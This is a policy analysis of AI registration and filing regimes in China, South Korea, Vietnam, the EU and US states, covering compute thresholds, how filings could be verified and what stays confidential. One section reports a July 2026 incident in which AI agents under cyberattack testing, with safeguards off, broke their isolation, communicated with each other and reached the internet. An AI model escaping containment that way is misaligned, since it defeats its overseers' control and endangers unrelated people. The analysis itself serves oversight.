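| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster and now make up 43% of the combined total, up from 26% at the end of 2024. A growing share of companies seem to be building on other companies' models instead of putting their own through the national review. The latest totals come from the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, and the earlier ones from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

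China's total of 1,245 counts registered generative AI services, not models or companies, and one company can offer several services, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). About a quarter of the filed services are in Beijing, which had 325 by late October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

Some of the services belong to foreign companies. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reports that Apple and Samsung were among seven phone makers whose on-device AI completed the filing in July 2026. Apple later had to add tablets and laptops as further uses, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), which suggests that a filing covers only a particular use of a model. If a service offered from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

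The public sees very little of this information. When the CAC released its first list of generative AI services in April 2024, each entry gave only the model's name, the company that filed, its location and the filing number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. The entries left out the model's capabilities, size and test results. China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) explains that anyone has been able to search the older algorithm register online since March 2022. That register has a less strict filing procedure, but its entries are more informative and include a short account of how the algorithm works, where the company uses it and for what purpose.

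Officials and others who take part in the assessments must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, and the rules on generative AI extend this duty to state secrets. The blocked keywords are probably the most sensitive part of a file. Publishing them would help people get around the filter and show what each company thinks the government wants to suppress.

The lists also contain only completed filings. A researcher who can't find a chatbot on them doesn't know whether its owner never applied, is still waiting, failed the tests or didn't need to file. Nobody outside government can work out what share of applicants fail.

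### Registration or licensing?

The Chinese term for both filings is *bei'an*, which means putting something on record. Chinese law distinguishes this from an administrative licence, which ministries and regulators can't create through their own rules, such as those of 2022 and 2023. Under the 2023 measures, a provider must obtain any permit that another law requires, as well as filing. The 2022 rules give online news as an example of a service that needs a permit.

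"Filing" is an accurate name for what China requires for recommendation algorithms. A company can file after launch, officials must accept complete paperwork, and the main sanction is for companies that don't file or that lie in their filings. Officials can also inspect an algorithm and demand changes, whether or not the company has filed.

China's filing for generative AI services is in effect a licence, because officials examine the service in advance and can reject a complete and honest application if they don't like how the model behaves. Pi and colleagues likewise classify the system as approval before market entry. China's example shows that a government can keep a national list, but not that the list will stay as undemanding as McKernon and colleagues want.

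Filing in China is a form of licensing rather than registration, because a service must pass to be approved. There are good reasons to think that the process has become routine. The regulator has approved more than 1,200 services, fairly quickly, and the main pass mark is public. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is still a long time for a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks.

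The approvals may mainly reflect how well applicants have learned what officials want. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that political requirements are increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and run. The 2023 measures require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or contains false information. A company that expects officials to test its model on these subjects will train it accordingly before applying, so the review can influence a model even if officials never reject it.

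Provincial officials already receive a working model, with its filters off, before the public can use it. They could also add questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks to the tests without a new statute, if they had people who could judge the answers. The existing list of risks concerns content, so a good result is weak evidence of what a model might do when it acts on its own with access to other computers.

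A company whose application uses a filed model gets a number from a local office with less paperwork, but only because the model has already passed the national review.

### Enforcement and newer rules

Chinese regulators have pursued companies that skip the filing. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 whose first phase targeted unfiled models, along with tutorials and products that broke the rules. Shanghai's regulator had 15 large platforms, including Bilibili (video) and Pinduoduo (shopping), remove unfiled AI products and advertisements for them. By June 2025, platforms there had blocked or removed more than 820,000 pieces of content and taken over 2,700 AI agents offline. These totals also cover other violations, such as unauthorised face and voice cloning, so they don't show how many services had failed to file.

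Local penalties have mostly been for content and missing filings. Platforms are important to enforcement because a small developer that ignores the CAC still needs an app store or website to reach its users.

A second campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in its first phase, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the official lists. Some of those products may have been filed but broken other rules, but the gap suggests that a large part of the market operates outside the registers.

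Since 2025, China has added several duties alongside filing. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. Separate rules for AI services that imitate human interaction, such as virtual companions, came into force in July 2026, and one such service completed its filing in September or October. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) treats these rules as the latest step in a system that began with recommendation algorithms.

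Incident reporting deadlines are also much shorter than in the American state laws. Measures issued in September 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a cybersecurity incident above a set severity to the provincial regulator. A practice guide for generative AI services, which isn't binding in the way the measures are, recommends reporting at once if serious incidents happen five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might harm society. Its examples of serious incidents include a large data leak and a grave violation of socialist values, only the first of which a Californian official would consider a safety problem.

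The largest gap in the filing system is that it doesn't cover models a company never offers to the public. A draft on AI ethics, published for comment in August 2025, would start to close this gap. It would require outside experts to review research on certain subjects, including highly autonomous decision-making and systems that can steer public opinion, after the researchers' own institution has reviewed it. This would cover laboratory work, but the list of subjects is short and the draft doesn't create a register from the reviews.

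China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article that supports AI development and calls for better risk monitoring, but it adds no new filing requirement. China still has no general AI law. In July 2026 its main planning agency said it would speed up work on one, according to Merits & Tree. Such a law could give a firmer legal basis to the review of generative AI services, which now rests on one sentence in interim measures.

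### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's revised Cybersecurity Law both took effect in January 2026, according to Merits & Tree's January issue. Article 32 of the South Korean act requires the developer of a sufficiently large AI system to identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The developer must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

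The decree that accompanies the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, the figure that California and New York use. The system must also use the most advanced technology of its time and be capable of affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. A company can calculate its compute, but the other two conditions are open to argument. When the law took effect, officials reportedly said they knew of no system, Korean or foreign, that met all three conditions. That may have changed, because developers have released much more capable models during 2026.

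The developer sends the ministry an account of how it manages risk. It doesn't apply for approval or receive a number, and the Act doesn't set up a register of models. In theory, a developer could comply fully without ever giving the ministry a list of its other models.

The duty to appoint a domestic representative applies to many more companies. A foreign AI business without an office in South Korea must appoint one if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, earned at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services, or averaged at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year. It must tell the ministry whom it has appointed. The representative submits the risk results, if any are due, and handles requests to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", the Act's term for AI in fields such as health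 care, hiring and lending. If the representative breaks these rules, the law treats the foreign company as having done so.

This gives the ministry someone in the country to hold to account. A business that has no large model of its own, and so would never meet a compute threshold, can still be covered because it has many users.

Penalties are light. A company that appoints no representative faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For the large systems covered by Article 32, the ministry would first have to order the company to correct its failure, and could fine it only if it ignored the order. Neither the Act nor the decree appears to require the ministry to publish the risk results or a list of representatives, so in practice only the regulator sees what companies file.

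### Vietnam's notifications

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, with no compute threshold. Each provider classifies its own system before putting it into use.

A high-risk system could seriously harm life, health, people's rights or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. A shop's chatbot that customers might mistake for an employee would probably be medium-risk, and a spam filter low-risk.

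The provider of a high- or medium-risk system must keep a file that supports its classification and report that classification to the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal. This requirement covers more systems than registration in the EU, where nobody would have to enter the shop's chatbot in the database of high-risk systems. A provider that can't decide on a category can ask the ministry for guidance.

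Vietnam's law is weakest at the boundary between medium and low risk. Providers of low-risk systems don't have to notify anyone, although the law encourages them to publish basic information. If a provider wrongly classifies a system as low-risk, officials therefore have no record of that classification to question. The EU avoided this problem, after some argument, by making companies register the systems they claim are exempt.

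In Vietnam, the provider of a high-risk system must notify the authorities and also assess, before use, whether the system meets the law's requirements. If the system is on a list issued by the prime minister, an approved body must certify it, which makes the process closer to licensing. A medium-risk system can go ahead once its provider has sent the notice. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact in the country, and a commercial presence or authorised representative if certification is compulsory.

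The law also creates a national database of AI systems, connected to the portal. The law leaves much of the detail to the government and does not appear to settle which fields the public can read. The ministry could publish only names and risk categories, or enough about each system for a patient or customer to complain. The database will take time to fill, because systems in use before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if used in health care, education or finance.

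## Who is covered: the same developers tested against each regime

The table below leaves out the bills before Congress, because none has passed.

| Regime | Unit of registration | Trigger | Timing | What officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential registry (2024 proposal) | Model | 10^26 operations, very large size or data, or 10^23 operations in a high-risk field | Before release, then twice a year | Technical details, test results, security measures | Whether a model is on the register |
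| US Commerce Department rule (proposed 2024, never in force) | Company, with its training runs and clusters | More than 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months | Training plans, security measures, test results | Nothing |
| California | None; reports cover models and developers | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | On release; quarterly for internal use; 15 days for incidents | Summaries of internal-use risks, incident reports | Transparency reports; safety frameworks of large developers |
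| New York (from January 2027) | Large developer | As in California | Before operating in the state, then every two years; 72 hours for incidents | Company details, summaries of internal-use risks, incident reports | List of large developers; same documents as in California |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | Large developer | As in California | Before operating in the state; 72 hours for incidents; yearly audits from 2028 | As in New York, plus redacted audit reports | As in New York, plus redacted audit reports |
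| EU, general-purpose models | Model | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to | Notification, incident reports, documentation on request | Summary of training content; a list of models, not yet published |
| EU, high-risk systems (probably from December 2027) | System | Use in a listed field, such as hiring | Before sale or use | Full entry | Most entries, but not those for police or migration |
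| China, generative AI | Service | Public service able to influence opinion | Before launch | Test accounts, security assessment, blocked keywords | Name, company, location, filing number |
| South Korea | None; reports cover large systems | 10^26 operations and two further conditions | After the developer assesses its risks | Results of risk management | Nothing |
| Vietnam | System | Medium or high risk, as the provider classifies it | Before use | Classification | Not yet settled |

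### Four invented developers

Suppose that in 2027 four companies each offer a chatbot to the public in all these places. Company A trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations and earned $200 million the year before. Company B used 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $300 million. Company C also used 2 × 10^26 operations but earned $5 billion. Company D downloaded an open-weight model that another company had trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and refined it with another 10^24 operations.

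| Regime | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model rules | Notification and all systemic-risk duties | Same as A | Same as A | Nothing |
| California | Nothing | Transparency and incident reports | Same as B, plus safety framework, risk results and internal-use summaries | Probably nothing |
| New York | Nothing | Same as in California | Same as in California, plus registration | Probably nothing |
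| Illinois | Nothing | Same as in California | Same as in New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Probably nothing |
| China | Full filing | Full filing | Full filing | Full filing |
| South Korea's risk report | Nothing | Only if the system meets the two further conditions | Same as B | Unclear |

A must notify the European Commission and take on every systemic-risk duty. It has no duties in the three American states, because its model used less than a third of the compute needed to count as a frontier model. A's maximum EU fine is €15 million, which is more than 7% of its yearly revenue, while C's maximum is 3% of its revenue.

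Under the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, whether A must register depends on how it divided its compute between parameters and data. By the rule of six, 3 × 10^25 operations could train 50 billion parameters on 10^14 tokens, and A would have to register because of the amount of data. If A instead used the same compute to train 200 billion parameters on 2.5 × 10^13 tokens, it probably wouldn't have to register.

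B must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents in all three states, but it doesn't register in New York or Illinois. It also doesn't have to assess catastrophic risk, although its model took the same amount of compute as C's. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026), B may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but it can comply by making no statement about it.

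The revenue test is meant to spare small companies paperwork, but B is small only in revenue. Its training run cost about $140 million at the chip prices Heim and Koessler assume. A company that can raise that much from investors can afford to test its model and write up the results. The EU rules and the abandoned Commerce rule have no revenue test, so they treat B and C alike.

The states also use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if B's revenue tripled to $900 million in 2027, B would still count as a smaller developer until January 2028. If C bought B, B would probably become a large developer at once, because the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) counts the revenue of any company that controls B. A minority investment from C would not change B's status unless it gave C control.

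C must meet every requirement in the frontier-model rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers offer their models across the country. That seems right for the public documents, because C can write one framework and one transparency report for all three states. But it still has to file two registrations and send incident reports to three states.

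D falls outside most of these rules. It would become a provider under the EU's one-third rule only if it used more than 5 × 10^25 operations, and it used a fiftieth of that. The American states probably exclude it too, because their definition of a frontier developer is based on the compute each company used itself.

That definition can leave a model with no responsible developer. Suppose the original company had used 9 × 10^25 operations and D had added 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model, but neither company used 10^26 operations itself. Read literally, the law requires no transparency report from either. A court might avoid this by attributing the whole total to D, though the phrase "the person has used" makes that difficult.

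D's duties are much heavier where the law depends on how a model is used. In China it would need the full filing, because it retrained the model. If it sold a version for ranking job applicants in Europe, it would have to enter that product in the database of high-risk systems. Basing duties on use makes sense for a modified model, since D decides what its product is for.

### How a fixed threshold ages

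A threshold of 10^26 operations will cover a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, frontier training compute doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

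A registry could handle that growth, given that China's regulator already lists 1,245 services. An office that had to read a long safety report on each model would find it harder. Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. That would reduce the number of notifications, and developer A would no longer have to notify anyone.

Better algorithms create the opposite problem by letting developers build capable models below the threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations needs 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed halves every eight or nine months, which would put the figure between 1.3 and 1.6 × 10^25.

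These estimates are from 2024 or earlier, and the result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. After two years, the same capability would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations if the annual improvement were twofold, or 4 × 10^24 if it were fivefold, which is below even the EU's threshold. The compute needed for dangerous skills could also fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for average performance.

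At the threefold rate, A could use its 3 × 10^25 operations in two years to train a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^26 today. That model would be better than B's or C's current one, but A would still have no obligations in California, New York or Illinois.

Some improvements don't show up in training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It reasons at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the gain from this kind of reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in algorithms. He was describing his own company's product, but even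 a 100-fold gain would be enough to make a fixed compute threshold unreliable.

### Deciding what counts

Developers near the threshold also need to know which computing operations count toward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that refinement after the initial training had grown to between 10% and 20% of total compute by 2025, compared with the 1% that Heim and Koessler assumed. The state laws count refinement, but other questions about what to count remain open.

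Suppose a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for its final training run and refinement, 1.5 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data with an older model, and 10^25 on a stretch of training that failed and had to be repeated. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, which makes the company a frontier developer, but without the failed stretch the total is 9.5 × 10^25 and the company doesn't qualify. New York's definition mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not artificial data or failed runs.

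The method of counting can matter just as much. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a company declares as 10^25 operations, although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration would be correct by the rule of six, but an inspector who counted the operations the chips performed would get a total 50% higher.

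Distillation is a larger gap. A developer uses a powerful model, or its answers, to train a smaller one with similar abilities, so the smaller model benefits from the compute used for the larger one. New York's 2025 text covered distilled models with compute costs above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the current threshold. The final Act has no distillation clause.

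The old clause applied only to developers that had already spent over $100 million training frontier models, so it would have covered fewer companies than it seems to. It would mainly have affected the small models that a company like C distils from its own flagship. C can now release such a model without a transparency report, even if it does nearly everything the flagship can. An unrelated start-up that trained a small model on C's answers would probably not have been covered under either version.

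The companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish their training compute, so outsiders usually can't tell which models are near the threshold and have to estimate from incomplete information. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, a figure that may have been revealed by accident and may be wrong. By the rule of six, a model of that size would need about 1.7 × 10^14 training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, ten times as many as Llama 3.1 had. o1-mini therefore probably didn't cross the threshold, but the estimate depends on one doubtful number and leaves out much of the later training.

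### Can anyone check a filing?

Even officials who receive a compute figure have limited means to check it. Ansari points out that the EU had no independent technical way to verify what developers reported, and neither did the US while Biden's order was in force.

According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), it isn't clear what a registry should record about models that change frequently, or how anyone could verify the entries. A chatbot may combine several models with filters on its inputs and outputs, and its owner can replace any of these parts after filing. Reuel and colleagues also found no way for a developer to prove that it had used the compute needed to train a particular model.

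Researchers have worked on such proofs, known as proof-of-learning. Training involves many random choices, so a developer that keeps a record of them can show that it did the work. This is useful in a dispute over who owns a stolen model, but less useful to a regulator, who needs to know that a company did not use more compute than it declared. A company could prove that it used 9 × 10^25 operations without disclosing the rest.

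The most practical way to check how much compute a developer claims to have used is to look at its cloud bills. At the speed in the Commission's example of a model trained on H100 chips, 10^26 operations take about 57 million chip-hours. If a cloud company's records showed that a customer had used 60 million chip-hours on one project, a claim of 5 × 10^25 operations would need explaining. Ansari rates such records as usable now, but a cloud company can't see what its customers run on their own chips or through other cloud companies.

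Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by how each uses power and network connections. In one set of experiments, it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise a training run.

A stricter method would have inspectors repeat part of the training. The developer would save regular snapshots of the model's weights and file a short digital fingerprint of each, with a record of the data and settings. Inspectors could then rerun recorded steps on a computing cluster that both sides trust and check that they lead from one snapshot to the next. Reuel and colleagues note that randomness makes exact repetition difficult and that the method has to work efficiently for the largest models. The cluster would also have to be secure enough for a company to trust it with its most valuable files.

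*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could eventually provide the evidence themselves by issuing signed measurements of their work, which a developer would attach to its filing. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough, so regulators are unlikely to have it before the early 2030s.

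For now, registries depend mainly on penalties for false filings and on employees who report them. These may be enough for a company well above the threshold, since hundreds of people would know its filing was false. They are less reliable for a company just below the threshold, because a small, defensible choice about what to count decides whether it must file.

### Registering companies by what they spend

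One attraction of a rule based on the developer instead of the model is that accountants already check how much a company spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball co-wrote the proposal before he joined the White House's science office.

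Supporters of regulating AI developers as a whole compare them to banks. US regulators approve medicines one at a time because a drug changes little once it is on sale, but they supervise a bank as a whole because a failure in its procedures can make a sound product risky overnight. AI companies update their models constantly, and many dangers come from how the company behaves. A foreign spy could steal a training method, an employee could sabotage a safety system, or several small models could together do what none of them could do alone. A rule based on the properties of a single model may not cover any of these dangers.

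Their approach also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. Under the state laws, a developer must decide whether an update is substantial enough to need another transparency report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or offering. If it took a risky step between reports, it would have to disclose that too.

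The proposal would change who counts as large. Suppose B earns $300 million but spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI research. The proposal would cover B, but New York wouldn't require it to register. Now suppose C is a retailer with $5 billion in revenue that spent $200 million on its only AI project. New York would require C to register because of its revenue, but C would fall well below the proposal's spending trigger. AI spending seems the better measure of how near a company is to the frontier.

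Companies might try to stay under the limit by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. It may be harder to distinguish AI research from ordinary software development, and a company with $1.1 billion of AI research spending would have good reason to reclassify some of it.

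A more serious objection is that small firms may also build dangerous models. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations, or about $70 million of chip rental, would cost about $8 million two years later, even if chip prices didn't fall. That is less than a hundredth of the trigger, and a specialised biological model can cost far less.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread this widely, and admit they "do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They suggest a separate rule if the number of smaller firms involved is manageable. Otherwise, they favor heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, because strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

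They still think officials should watch the largest developers, since new dangers are likely to appear there first. That is a persuasive reason to cover B and C, but not to ignore A, whose next model may have abilities that officials first learned about from C's filings two years earlier. Under a company-based rule, officials would learn what to look for from the largest developers, but they would need another trigger to find it in smaller companies.

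The state laws already mix the two approaches. A developer is covered once it trains one large enough model, and its revenue then determines how much it must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixed trigger a sensible intermediate step. Such a trigger still has the weaknesses of a compute threshold, because a company that spends billions on many models of 9 × 10^25 operations each never becomes a frontier developer.

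### Models that nobody has released

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a test case for when the duty to file should begin, because most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. Narayan explains that OpenAI was evaluating the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had turned off the safeguards that would normally block them. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and then reached the internet.

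ML Strategies (2026) stresses that the California and New York laws also apply to models that companies use only internally, but this is true of only some duties. Suppose that in 2027 C finishes training a model on 5 July, and its agents break out of a test environment a week later. C would owe no transparency report, because it hasn't offered the model to anyone. New York's register would list C but not this model. C's confidential summary for the quarter would be due by 30 October, more than three months after the breakout, and C might argue that a model under test wasn't yet in internal use.

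C's safety framework would apply sooner. New York requires the framework to describe how C reviews the risks before using a model extensively within the company, and how it deals with models that get around oversight. C can be fined for breaking its own rules. But one evaluation may not count as extensive use, and the framework is a general document that wouldn't mention the new model.

Officials would have known about the model earlier under two of the regimes. If C had planned the run by early January and started training in February, the Commerce Department would have learned of it from the January notice under the abandoned rule. The European Commission would also have received a notification before training finished, if C intended to offer the model in Europe. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would have had no entry until the model's release.

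An early notice alone wouldn't have prevented the attack. Officials would also have needed to ask how C planned to isolate its agents during testing, understand the answer, and have some way to make C improve a weak design. The Commerce rule at least provided for detailed security questions after each notice. A filing on the day of release can help protect customers, but it comes too late to prevent an accident during testing, which may endanger people with no connection to the company.

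B would have even less to file, because it doesn't have to produce a framework or internal-use summaries. If its unreleased model broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, B probably wouldn't have to tell California, New York or Illinois about the attack or the model.

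## Why some information is kept for regulators, and the case against

The detailed security questions in the Commerce Department's rule could only sensibly be answered in private. A company that publicly described the weak points of its test environment would help people exploit them. Nearly every registry therefore withholds some information from the public, but there is disagreement over how much to withhold.

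Companies and legislators give three reasons for showing some information only to regulators, and the secrecy protects different people in each case. The first is to protect trade secrets, which are worth money to a company because its rivals don't know them. The second is to keep details of how a company guards its weights or data centres from thieves and saboteurs, who might use a stolen model against others. The third is to avoid information hazards, which are risks that someone will use true information to cause harm. The usual example is a detailed result from a test of whether a model can help people make weapons, which could harm people who have no connection with the company.

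The distinction between trade secrets and dangerous information matters when a company asks for secrecy. A company can reveal its own trade secrets, but it shouldn't publish information that endangers others. It also shouldn't be able to protect an ordinary commercial secret by calling it dangerous.

McKernon and colleagues list the information that they think could be hazardous to publish:

- where the company's hardware is, and who has access to the model and its training data;
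- the model's design and size, its training algorithms, and the amounts of compute and data used;
- the results of capability tests, risk assessments and surveys of other uses for the model.

The list mixes all three reasons. The location of a data centre is a security matter, and test results are an information hazard. Size and compute are mainly commercial, though McKernon and colleagues also worry that publishing them would encourage a race in which developers neglect safety to reach a milestone first. They cite *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of competing AI teams by Stuart Armstrong and others, in which the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. The model assumes that the first team to succeed gains enormous power. Even if that is right, the risk of a race is a weak reason to keep a compute figure from the public, because rivals can already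 learn more about who is ahead from the test scores that companies advertise.

McKernon and colleagues also argue that a government could set up a private registry faster, because it would face less public scrutiny, fewer legal complications and less resistance from AI companies. The last two are fair points about getting a law passed. Less scrutiny helps the office that runs the registry, but it doesn't obviously help anyone else.

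### What other industries keep secret

McKernon and colleagues draw on several precedents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes basic information about drugs and whether it has approved them, but keeps proprietary details such as clinical trial data confidential. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, the public can see how a substance is classified and labelled, but not its full composition or how companies make it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of the amount and location of nuclear material worldwide, and only authorised staff and member states can read most of them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate arms export controls, publishes its general policies but not individual licences.

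These examples are a better argument for a partly open registry than for one that shows the public only whether a model is listed. The FDA also publishes its reviewers' assessments of approved drugs, with some passages removed, and even the IAEA publishes yearly totals. REACH lets a chemical company keep its manufacturing process confidential but makes summaries of toxicity studies public, including any finding that the product causes cancer.

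In each of these three systems, someone also checks the confidential files. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the trial data don't convince its reviewers. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites and compare what they find with the accounts. The European Chemicals Agency examines some of the files it receives and can demand more tests. The public can accept secrecy more easily when the people who read a file can test its contents and act on them. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would also keep information secret, but without compulsory tests, inspections or a power to refuse approval. Hadfield's comparison with tax has the same weakness, since tax authorities can audit the companies whose accounts they keep secret.

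### The argument step by step

The case for regulator-only access depends on five claims:

1. Some of what officials need to know would help people steal, sabotage or misuse a model.
2. Those people couldn't easily find it elsewhere.
3. Publication would help them more than it would help defenders, researchers and the public.
4. The government can keep the information safe.
5. Officials will examine it well enough that outsiders don't need to.

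If all five claims hold for a piece of information, only officials should see it. But if they hold for only part of a filing, that doesn't justify withholding the whole filing. The first claim, for example, is clearly true of an unrepaired security flaw but not of the company's postal address.

The information also varies in how easily attackers could find it elsewhere. Planning records and satellite pictures reveal the largest data centres, so leaving their addresses out of a registry protects very little. The names of the engineers who can copy a model's weights are much harder to find, and a spy could use them to choose whom to bribe or threaten. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot dangerous questions, but few people can judge whether the answers are right. A test report with experts' marks would show them which answers are correct.

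Whether publication helps attackers more than everyone else depends mostly on how much detail is published, for example about a company's tests of whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

| What it publishes | Help to an attacker | Help to others |
|---|---|---|
| That it ran such a test | None | They know the company looked |
| Whether the model reached the company's danger level | Slight: it may suggest which model to try | Customers, other developers and foreign governments learn of a problem |
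| The kind of test, the number and skill of participants, and who ran it | Very slight | Specialists can judge whether the test was good enough |
| The questions, the model's answers and the experts' marks | Possibly a lot | Specialists can repeat the test |

Publishing every row except the last would give the public most of the benefit and avoid most of the danger. This is the main weakness of a rule that keeps all test results confidential.

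Publishing the number of participants in a test would not help an attacker, but it can change how readers interpret the result. Suppose the company gives 20 people a safe task that requires similar skills, and lets ten of them use the model. Four of those ten succeed, compared with two of the ten without it. The success rate has doubled, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The company can truthfully write that it found "no significant" benefit from using the model. Without the numbers, a reader may take this to mean that the model is safe, when the test was too small to show much either way.

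The balance also depends on whether anyone can fix the problem. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the maker privately, wait about 90 days and then publish. The deadline puts pressure on slow companies, and the maker can send a fix to all its customers. A developer can fix a hosted model in much the same way, but it can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Nor can anyone fix people's biological vulnerabilities with an update. The argument for secrecy is therefore much stronger for a method of causing harm that has no defence than for a flaw that a company can fix quickly.

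### What companies publish without being told to

Before most of the new laws applied, companies largely decided for themselves what to withhold, and their choices are some evidence of which reason matters most to them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the compute used in its final training run. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025.

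Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each. The researchers also had to gather the information on six companies themselves, because those companies didn't submit reports.

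Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model. In 2025 it gave no figure, though it was still among the three most open companies. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

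Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models after release. They were more willing to publish capability and risk test results, though usually without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Trade secrets and fear of lawsuits explain this pattern better than fear of helping attackers, which would more likely lead companies to hide risk results and publish compute figures. The comparison isn't perfect, because companies may have removed dangerous details from the test results before publishing them.

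Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, also blame competition and fear of liability for the growing secrecy about training data. They assessed five of the public summaries that EU law requires, and four passed. The summary for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, earned top marks. As of March 2026 they had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. If small teams can write a good summary, a rich company can't argue that the work is too hard, but it can still object that a summary would reveal trade secrets, of which an open-source project has few.

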